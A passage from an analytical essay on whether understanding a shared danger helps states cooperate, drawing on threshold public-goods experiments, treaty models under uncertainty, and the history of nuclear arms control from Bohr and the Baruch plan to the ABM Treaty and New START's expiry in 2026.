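A chip is worth more to its buyer when the range of possible thresholds is narrower, because each chip then reduces the chance of catastrophe by more. If the range is *R* chips wide, each chip bought within it is worth 15 ÷ *R* + 0.05 euros to the buyer. This exceeds the €1 price only if *R* is below about 15.8, in which case the players can sustain full cooperation if they trust each other. With a wider range, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

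*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction by comparing five conditions, with ten groups of ten students in each. The first and last rows of the table probably report the same groups as in 2012, since the results match, so the study adds three new conditions rather than a replication of the original result.

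| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None for certain; 1 had a 7% chance |

Narrowing the range by four fifths, from 100 chips to 20, saved no groups. Narrowing it further, to 10, saved four groups for certain and gave the rest a chance. If real hazards work like this, years of research could leave governments no more willing to cooperate, and then a small further improvement could make a large difference.

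The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If each player stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the line would be at about 105 chips, and the players could sustain full cooperation even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. A leader who learns that a catastrophe would be far worse than he thought may therefore have reason to cooperate even if nobody can tell him exactly what would trigger it. This matters for dangers that could destroy whole states, because the loss would be so much larger than what states give up by showing restraint. But the leader must also believe that his own restraint noticeably reduces the risk.

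Knowing that a threshold exists can help even if nobody knows where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, compared the same game with a version that had no threshold, where each chip's only effect was to pay every player €0.05. The average group bought 49 chips with no threshold, 77 with an uncertain one and 151 with a known one. Players bought more chips when warned of a catastrophe, but 77 chips gave them no chance of avoiding it.

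### Warnings that arrive during the game

In these experiments the players had the same information throughout and bought chips only once. Governments can watch each other for years, and may get better information about a danger as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a study of this situation with 240 participants in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended up below the threshold, each player lost 90% of their remaining money.

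Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The rest at first knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132. Each condition had ten groups.

| What the players knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
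| Threshold of $120 | $119.00 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.40 | 30% | 42% |
| Wide warning, $84–156 | $109.40 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrow warning, $108–132 | $124.20 | 70% | 61% |

The wide warning had no significant effect. After the narrow one, groups paid significantly more than groups that received no warning, but the improvement in their chance of avoiding catastrophe was not statistically significant. With only ten groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. Even after the narrow warning, only two groups paid the $132 needed to be safe, although this was just $22 per player. Most groups aimed for only about $120, which left a 50% chance of catastrophe.

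The last column of the table is a slightly unfair measure of the warnings. A group that paid $100 had a 42% chance of success when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. After the wide warning, the same $100 gave only a 22% chance, because the warning had ruled out a low threshold as well as reducing the uncertainty.

The groups that received no warning still cooperated, so it is also misleading to say that cooperation collapsed in them. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that the best total for such a group was about $107, because paying enough to be safe would have cost the players everything they had. These groups paid $101, far more than the $11 that purely selfish players would have paid. Their high risk of catastrophe came mostly from the cost of safety, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's groups could afford to be safe but failed to cooperate.

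In a real crisis, governments may not even know the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) ran a similar ten-round game with 300 students. All ten groups that knew they needed €120 paid it. When players knew only the odds of each possible threshold, two groups out of ten paid €120 in the version where the odds favoured the middle of the range, and two out of ten did in the version where the odds were equal. When players did not know the odds either, one group out of ten paid €120 in one version and none did in another.

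In most of the uncertain conditions, groups that paid little in the first round kept paying little for the rest of the game. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that players who have no clear target look to each other for guidance, so a poor start is hard to recover from. Incentives alone cannot explain this, since the best total for the group was an equilibrium in every condition where the players knew the odds. Uncertainty about the danger can therefore undermine cooperation by making each side less sure what the others will do.

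One recent experiment appears to contradict all this. In *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025), 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each round had a 40% chance of a check, when players whose group had contributed less than a threshold lost everything they had earned. Groups contributed more when the threshold was a random number between 50 and 70 than when it was always 60, and they tended to aim for 70.

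But the range was narrow and the losses grew as the game went on. Giving an extra unit cost a player 0.6 units after his share of the return, and within the uncertain range it cut his chance of losing everything by about 1.9 percentage points. The extra unit therefore paid for itself once he had more than about 32 units to lose, and players in a cooperative group had that much by the second round. They were on the side of the dividing line where uncertainty can give people a reason to aim high. As in the 2012 experiment, uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

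### When states agree because they do not know who will gain

A leader who knows exactly how a danger would affect his country may be less willing to join an agreement than one who does not. When states do not know whether a rule will help or hurt them, each has reason to want a rule it could accept in either case. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), the political scientist Oran Young includes this "veil of uncertainty" in institutional bargaining, his model of how states create international rules.

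Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, turned the idea into a formal model of three countries negotiating over pollution. They argue that similar countries form treaties more easily, and that countries are more alike before they learn how pollution affects each of them. They conclude that better scientific information may therefore do harm, and that countries should negotiate early. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in a paper with the same main title, extended the model to any number of countries.

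A numerical example based on Finus and Pintassilgo's formulas shows how learning can destroy a treaty. Three countries each benefit from every unit of pollution that any of them cuts. The benefit per unit is 1 for the first country, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. Cutting *y* units costs a country *y*² ÷ 2. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, and a country outside the treaty chooses the cuts that are best for itself.

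Before the countries learn which of them has which benefit, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit. If all three join the treaty, each cuts 6 units and expects 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one stays out, it cuts 2 units, the others cut 4 each, and it expects 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. It gains nothing by staying out, so the full treaty is stable. Once the countries learn their benefits, they have different reasons to stay:

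| Country's benefit per unit | Payoff in the full treaty | Payoff if it alone leaves | Payoff if there is no treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

The country that benefits least leaves the treaty. The other two cannot sustain one by themselves, because the country with a benefit of 2 would get 9.5 with a treaty and 10 without one. The total cut falls from 18 units to 6, and the three countries' combined payoff falls from 54 to 29. If the benefits were different, two countries might keep a treaty, but in Na and Shin's model the three never all stay in one once they know who gains.

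The treaty behind the veil is less secure than it sounds. A country expects 18 whether or not it joins, and it joins only because Finus and Pintassilgo assume that indifferent countries do. The incentive to join is stronger if countries must decide before they learn their benefits but can choose their cuts afterwards. A country that stays out then expects the average of 10.5, 18 and 22.5, which is 17, while a member still expects 18. But this requires the country with the lowest benefit to stay in after learning that the treaty brings it nothing. Real governments can often withdraw, so uncertainty may help them sign an agreement that breaks down once they learn their benefits.

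Payments between countries can solve the problem. In the example, the country with the highest benefit could give 11 units of its payoff to the country with the lowest and 1 to the other. The three would then have 11, 19 and 24, and each would do better in the treaty than by leaving. Finus and Pintassilgo find that with such payments, differences between countries can become an advantage. Leaders need to know who gains to work out who should pay whom, so knowledge that would destroy a treaty without payments can help them design one that works.

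### Which uncertainty to remove

The experiments and the treaty models are compatible because they concern different uncertainties. Learning where a shared threshold lies can give every state the same new reason to act, while learning who gains from a treaty gives some states a reason to join and others a reason to leave.

Suppose instead that the countries in the treaty model are always alike but do not know how much they all benefit. The benefit per unit is either 1 for all of them or 3 for all of them, with equal probability. If they form the full treaty without finding out, each again expects 18. If they find out first, they can make small cuts when the benefit is low and large cuts when it is high, and each expects 22.5 on average. No country has more reason to leave than before, so better information makes the treaty more valuable in this case.

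Researchers do not agree that the pattern holds in every model. Finus and Pintassilgo report that Kolstad's *Systematic uncertainty in self-enforcing international environmental agreements* (2007) and later papers by Kolstad and Ulph confirmed that learning can hurt cooperation. Kolstad studied uncertainty about the overall level of benefits, which all countries shared. Finus and Pintassilgo avoid the simpler cost function used in those papers because it makes countries always choose an extreme, such as cutting nothing or as much as they can. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* finds that with many countries, it makes no significant difference whether they negotiate before or after learning. *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty* (Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel, 2014) describes a model in which all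 countries may join a treaty only if they are unsure whether damage will suddenly increase, a risk that depends on how much they pollute.

A government cannot always reduce one uncertainty without reducing another. A study that shows how many destroyed satellites would make an orbit unusable may also show which countries depend on that orbit most. States are also less uncertain about how an agreement would affect each of them when they already know who is ahead. A country with a large lead in a weapon does not need a scientific panel to tell it that it would lose more from a ban than its rivals would.

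The veil is a weaker objection to the claim that leaders must understand a technology than it first appears. Countries behind it know what pollution does, how much it costs to reduce, and how their choices affect each other. The only thing they do not know is which country will gain most. The model therefore does not show states agreeing without strategic understanding, but it does count against the view that better understanding always makes agreement more likely.

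### From student games to governments

The threshold experiments are good evidence that people can understand a shared danger and still fail to prevent it, but much weaker evidence about how often governments would fail. A student who lost the game went home with less money, while a minister who misjudges a catastrophe may lose his country. Experience matters too, since climate negotiators in Paris responded less to forecasts than students did. Even the students departed somewhat from the theory, which predicts that selfish players in the 100–200 condition would buy no chips. The average group bought 77.

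The players were also equals who acted for themselves, whereas states differ in wealth, power and exposure to danger, and their leaders answer to voters, parties and armies. In most of the experiments the players knew the exact size of the loss and the odds of every threshold, but no government knows either about a new technology. The precision that was enough in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how precise a real warning would have to be. Hurlstone and colleagues describe their narrow warning as similar to Barrett and Dannenberg's 145–155 range, but their warning allowed an error of 10% either side of the middle, while the 145–155 range allowed only about 3%.

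Hurlstone and colleagues point out another problem with waiting for a precise warning. The best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop.

Governments, unlike the students, can also change the rules. The students could make promises, but they could not punish anyone who broke them or reward anyone who kept them. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of an uncertain threshold is too weak to deter free riders, countries need to enforce cooperation themselves, and they cite the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty as an example. In the 100–200 game, a fine of more than €0.80 for each costly chip a player failed to buy would have made buying the better choice, even if no one knew where the threshold was.

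## Nuclear arms control after leaders changed their minds

Nuclear arms control provides the best historical evidence for the claim, because some American and Soviet leaders changed their minds about nuclear weapons before they agreed to limit them. The most important case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the two superpowers agreed to stay almost defenceless against each other's missiles. The rationale for such a treaty depends on an unfamiliar argument about how a rival responds to a defence.

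### Why a defence can lead to more missiles

A country that relies on deterrence wants its enemy to know that it could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Suppose the country wants to be sure of landing 200 warheads, and expects 200 to survive such an attack. If the enemy then builds a defence, nobody can say how many warheads it will stop. Cautious planners who fear that it will stop 80% will build until they expect 1,000 to survive, so that 200 still get through. If the defence stops only 20%, 800 will get through, four times as many as before the enemy built it.

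A missile defence can also make a surprise attack more tempting. A system that could not stop 1,000 missiles might stop the 100 left after a first strike. A country with such a system therefore looks as if it is preparing to strike first, which gives its rival a reason to fire early in a crisis.

American strategists and scientists worked out this reasoning in the 1950s and early 1960s. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter studied whether bombers and missiles would survive a surprise attack. The engineer Jerome Wiesner was staff director of the Gaither study, a government review of American defences in 1957, and became convinced that no defensive effort could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match it. Many senior officers thought the new theories "odd" because they seemed to imply that the United States should neither aim at Soviet missiles nor defend its own cities.

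Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that these experts formed an epistemic community, though one with several factions. In his account, the American government used their ideas as its basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the treaty put them into practice.

There is good evidence that the experts reached the president. In December 1966 the Defense Department warned in a draft memorandum to Lyndon Johnson, *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles faster than the previous year's intelligence estimate had forecast and had begun to build a defence around Moscow. Johnson discussed the American response with his military chiefs and a group of scientists on 4 January 1967. The attendance list in the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) includes Wiesner, James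 Killian, George Kistiakowsky and Herbert York, all of whom Adler lists among the first members of the President's Science Advisory Committee.

### McNamara and Kosygin

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, accepted the argument that one side's missile defences stimulate the other side's offence. He tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, of this at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. But Kosygin had already heard the argument from the British foreign secretary in London that February. According to American notes on the British record, in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin "fully understood" it.

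He rejected the conclusion. He said any child knew that offensive weapons were easier to buy, but asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way to kill people. He argued that nobody would have to fear nuclear war if every country could perfect its defences. He also predicted that governments would use any money they saved on defences to buy more offensive weapons.

At lunch on 23 June, McNamara made his case to Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused". According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, but Kosygin objected as if the plan would limit only defences. Johnson corrected him that afternoon, but Kosygin raised the same objection two days later.

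The setting was partly to blame. The lunch broke up before McNamara had finished, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later told an American colleague that McNamara had been much more convincing in private. But a clearer presentation would not have removed Kosygin's other objections. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said at lunch on 25 June that talk of cutting military budgets could only be academic while the Vietnam War continued, and he saw little chance of disarmament while the Middle East was unsettled.

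Kosygin's refusal is therefore poor evidence that ignorance prevents agreement. He understood, at least in outline, how the two sides' weapons affected each other. He misread the American offer, hoped for a world where defences worked, and wanted concessions on other matters first.

McNamara's conduct is evidence against the view that understanding produces restraint. In a September 1967 speech, he explained how each superpower's weapons lead the other to build more, and he also announced an American missile defence. The system, called Sentinel, was officially a light defence against China, with 15 sites in the continental United States and one each in Hawaii and Alaska. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer attributes the administration's difficulty partly to Johnson's fear that conservatives would punish him if he limited American defences without getting a Soviet limit in return.

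### How the Soviet position changed

In June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government would discuss limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The Soviet delegation began by saying that a country starting a nuclear war would be committing suicide, because its victim could still strike back. In April 1970 the Americans proposed to allow each side only one or two missile-defence bases, and the Soviets immediately accepted low limits in principle. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each side two bases, and the two countries later reduced the limit to one each.

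Meetings between scientists may help explain the change. Americans and Soviets had met in the Dartmouth group since 1959, and a disarmament study group named after the chemist Paul Doty met for ten years from 1965. The Pugwash conferences also brought together scientists from both blocs. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann gave a paper on missile defence and the arms race, three years before Kosygin heard the argument in London.

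The idea could have reached Moscow through these meetings, but there were other routes. At Glassboro, Kosygin complained about a speech by McNamara, so he had evidently learned about the American position from McNamara's public statements. Kosygin's answers also show that a leader can hear the argument, repeat it correctly and still reject it. If scientists caused the change of policy, then after 1967 they must have changed what Soviet leaders wanted as well as what they knew.

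There is little direct evidence that they did. Maurer notes that Soviet documents are scarce and that evidence about Soviet motives is limited and mixed. Scholars also disagree about when Soviet military thinking began to change. Michael MccGwire dated the change to the end of 1966, while Christoph Bluth put it in 1964 and 1965, a view that Adler supports with a flurry of Soviet articles from those years. By either account, the change began before Glassboro.

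### Other reasons for the treaty

Adler accepts that Soviet leaders had several other reasons to sign. They thought the Americans had a strong technological lead, wanted to make their new equality with the United States permanent, and hoped to improve relations and move money to the civilian economy.

Missile parity alone could explain the timing. The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in intercontinental missiles in 1965 but had overtaken it in land-based ones by 1970. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), a 1968 news commentary later republished online, argued that the Soviet general staff would never have approved negotiations unless it could deal from a position of strength. On this view, Soviet leaders had more to gain from a freeze once they had caught up, and they did not have to learn anything new about missile defence.

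There were also doubts that the technology would work. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued in *Scientific American* that an attacker could defeat the planned American system with decoys and other cheap measures. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured defences, complained that about 90% of the scientists who normally spoke publicly on such matters opposed them. A leader who expects a weapon to fail gives up little by limiting it, whatever he thinks about arms races.

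Officials in Nixon's administration never agreed on why they wanted the treaty. Secretary of State William Rogers and the arms control director, Gerard Smith, believed that missile defences were destabilising. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American computers and electronics would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet one. They proposed Safeguard, a defence with 12 sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding its first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favour of funding.

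Maurer argues that this vote changed Laird's and Packard's position without changing their minds about defences. If Congress would pay for only two sites, they wanted to hold the Soviets to two as well. When the Senate later seemed willing to fund more, they regretted the offer the Americans had already made. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American bases for each Soviet one. Later it suggested that the United States have thousands of interceptors while the Soviets kept only their base at Moscow. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, concluded that the Soviets would accept only equal limits.

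Laird, Packard and their allies did win terms that left them some hope. The treaty allowed testing at agreed ranges and research into new kinds of defence, and it let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. They saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics improved. Kissinger shared aims with both camps. In a May 1969 memorandum to Nixon, he hoped for an agreement that would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

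The treaty therefore did not depend on everyone agreeing that defences cause arms races. But that argument helped to create the opposition in Congress that changed Laird's and Packard's minds. Adler quotes Michael Brenner's judgement that expert testimony discredited the administration's simple assumption that more arms meant more security. The scientists may have influenced the treaty more by persuading senators than by persuading Kosygin.

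Adler's account also explains why the treaty limited missile defenses, which the desire to save money does not. Governments can save money by limiting almost any weapon, but before the 1960s few people would have thought of limiting defenses. But Soviet fear of American electronics would also explain why Moscow wanted to limit missile defenses in particular. The treaty is moderate evidence that understanding helps states agree. It can't refute the claim that understanding is necessary, because leaders on both sides knew the central argument years before they signed.

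### The warheads that the agreements left free

The superpowers also signed an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had already begun deploying multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which allow one missile to send warheads to several targets.

MIRVs make a first strike more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker could fire all its missiles and destroy only 500 silos. It would then have no missiles left, while its victim would have 500. With three warheads on each missile, the attacker could destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333.

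The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads, so the technology in which the United States had led began to alarm officials in Washington. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970.

If Kissinger meant this literally, it is a rare case of a decision maker admitting that he missed an agreement through lack of understanding. But scientists and members of Congress had explained the danger to him, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both superpowers to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. Kissinger also gave a different explanation in his memoirs, where he argued that giving up both missile defences and MIRVs would probably have guaranteed Soviet superiority. This suggests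 that he wanted MIRVs, rather than that he overlooked their effects.

The proposals the two sides made in 1970 fit this second explanation, because each government proposed a ban that suited it. The Americans, who had already tested MIRVs, offered to ban further tests and deployment, but only with on-site inspections that they expected the Soviets to refuse. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them catch up.

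Kissinger knew what MIRVs could do but probably gave too little weight to how the Soviets would respond. An official who had expected them to have larger MIRVed missiles within a few years would have valued the American lead less. But even with better judgment, Kissinger would have needed a Soviet government willing to stop testing while it was behind.

MIRVs also count against a simple version of the theory behind the ABM Treaty. American officials had defended them partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, so limits on defences should have reduced the need for them. But both sides kept adding warheads, and by 1990 each had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. Kosygin's prediction in London was closer to what happened than the hopes of the people who had lectured him, though the buildup does not prove that money saved on defences paid for the added warheads.

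### What changed Reagan and Gorbachev

The largest cuts in nuclear weapons came after 1985, under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Popular accounts often credit frightening events with changing their minds. Some of these accounts can be checked against diaries and speeches from the time.

On 10 October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed", but he took it as support for his existing policy. In the same entry he concluded that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

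In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, reported that it had alarmed Moscow. An American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", but the historian Simon Miles disputes that the danger was that serious. Reagan's diary shows a new understanding of how the Soviets saw the United States. On 18 November he wrote that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. The following January he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union.

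Reagan's horror of nuclear weapons predated the events of autumn 1983. He said in a radio address in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences that he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete.

In December 1983 American scientists published a study suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". Reagan mentioned the research in a February 1985 interview and compared it with volcanic eruptions that had brought snow in July. He had absorbed the idea, but he used it to argue for SDI as well as for arms reductions. Gorbachev himself said that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act, but he said this in 2000, long after the agreements.

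Similarly, Gorbachev was already pursuing nuclear disarmament before the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. He had halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and, in January 1986, proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. In a television address on 14 May, he linked the accident to the danger of nuclear war and extended the test halt. Chernobyl may have made him more determined or given him a better argument to use against his generals. He also had an economic reason for restraint, because military spending left less money for his reforms.

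### Why they still failed at Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986. They nearly agreed to halve their strategic weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep SDI research in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

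Reagan and Gorbachev both understood what a nuclear war would do, and both wanted deep cuts. They disagreed about missile defence, on which the superpowers had swapped positions since Glassboro. Reagan argued, much as Kosygin had, that it was better to defend people than to threaten them, while Gorbachev argued, much as McNamara had, that one side's defence would force the other to respond.

Distrust made the disagreement harder to settle. Reagan promised to share the defences once they were ready, but Gorbachev did not believe him, saying the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. Gorbachev thought an American shield could support a first strike. Reagan knew he had no such plan and saw the shield as insurance against cheating. Even if they had agreed on everything the shield could do, they could still have disagreed about how the United States would use it.

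Reagan and Gorbachev also seem to have overestimated how soon SDI would matter. Maurer writes that its new technologies were still too immature to justify testing or deployment when Reagan left office in 1989. Confining the programme to the laboratory for ten years might therefore have held the United States back much less than Reagan feared, although his supporters worried that Congress would stop funding it under such a limit. Gorbachev was demanding a major concession to prevent a deployment that was not imminent.

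By February 1987 Gorbachev had stopped demanding limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) as a condition for a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Soviet scientists had been arguing that SDI would not work well or that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, said publicly that month that arms cuts should not have to wait for a deal on SDI. In December Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. If the scientists influenced Gorbachev, they helped by making him less afraid of SDI. He also had political and economic reasons to want an agreement, and the record does not show which reason mattered most.

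### How the treaties ended

The ABM Treaty survived Reagan's presidency, but politicians who had always considered it temporary later ended it. By the late 1990s, many American conservatives believed missile defense technology was ready and that smaller states such as North Korea posed a new missile threat. Bill Clinton tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Maurer calls the withdrawal in some ways the "natural culmination" of the treaty's founding principles, because Laird's side had insisted on the withdrawal clause for such a situation.

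The Bush administration had access to everything McNamara had known, but it believed that the end of the Cold War had made his reasoning out of date. Russia reacted mildly at first, though the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, it abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences. He may have been explaining his motives or justifying weapons he wanted anyway, so the speech only weakly supports the theory that missile defences lead rivals to build up offensive weapons.

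Limits on offensive weapons lasted longer. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin suspended Russian participation, but both governments said they would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that this left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century.

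Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not accept the offer and called for a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quoted Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, as saying that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". China has more than 600 warheads and has been adding to them quickly, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

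It is unclear whether the two sides reached even an informal understanding. The arms control specialists Lewis and Stein discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that it was hard to imagine an informal extension and that both sides realised they had to start talks as soon as possible. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington still wanted a "better" agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September Peskov was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

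Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons together in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Reagan's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. Xi also proposed a crisis communication channel. Their declaration set no dates or mechanisms for the nuclear dialogue, according to Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026). This coordination is shallow, and no binding limit has replaced New START.

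The three leaders' bargaining positions do not depend on underestimating nuclear weapons, though public statements cannot show how well they understand nuclear strategy. China wants the United States and Russia to shrink their larger arsenals before it accepts limits. The United States wants China included, and Russia has replied that Britain and France should then be covered too. Trump said in Shenzhen, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

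## Why atomic control failed and the test ban was only partial

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted governments to agree on controls for nuclear weapons before any country had one. He met Winston Churchill in May and Franklin Roosevelt in August. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and start negotiating.

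The CERN Courier reports that Roosevelt listened sympathetically to Bohr's idea and Churchill rejected it angrily. In September the two leaders turned it down together. In their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they insisted on "the utmost secrecy" and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

Churchill understood the bomb's importance without Bohr's help. He had warned Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, that Germany or Russia might use it for "international blackmail". According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, he wanted Britain and the United States to keep a monopoly and use it to secure the peace. Bush doubted that any monopoly would last. In the same month that Churchill and Roosevelt rejected Bohr's idea, Bush and the chemist James Conant told the secretary of war that the lead would last no more than three or four years,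 according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history.

### A plan that came out of seven weeks of study

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control. It appointed five consultants, chaired by the public administrator David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Historians call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

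*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes how five consultants started far apart and, after studying the facts, agreed completely on the essentials of a plan. They expected others who went through the same process to have a similar experience. But all five were Americans, and none spoke for a government that would have to open its territory while another country still had the bomb.

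The consultants began their studies by looking for a way to make inspection work, but concluded that it could not provide security by itself. Most of the steps that produce fuel for a power station also produce material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with a lawful plant. A single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff as well as read instruments. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

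The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would know at once that it was illegal, whatever its owners said it was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the seizure would warn the others, and they would still have plants of their own.

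Even explaining this plan to other governments risked helping the Soviet Union build a bomb. The United States had to tell foreign delegates enough physics for them to see that it was hiding nothing important. Acheson's committee estimated that with these first disclosures, a country that could build a bomb in five years might do it as much as a year sooner.

The consultants left the order and timing of the steps to the diplomats. They wrote that these might decide whether states accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked.

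### Who would go first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no great power able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the controls were working.

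Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month, his draft treaty would have required states to ban atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
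| **Who runs dangerous plants** | An international authority | An international authority | National governments |
| **When the United States gives up its bombs** | At a stage for negotiators to decide | After controls are working | Within three months |
| **What happens to violators** | Other states get early warning and decide how to respond | Fixed penalties that no state can veto | National penalties, with the Security Council veto intact |

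Baruch and Gromyko spent much of their time arguing about the veto. Acheson thought it made little difference, because a UN veto would not stop other states from going to war with one that broke the treaty. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were already calling Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic" on the day he proposed it.

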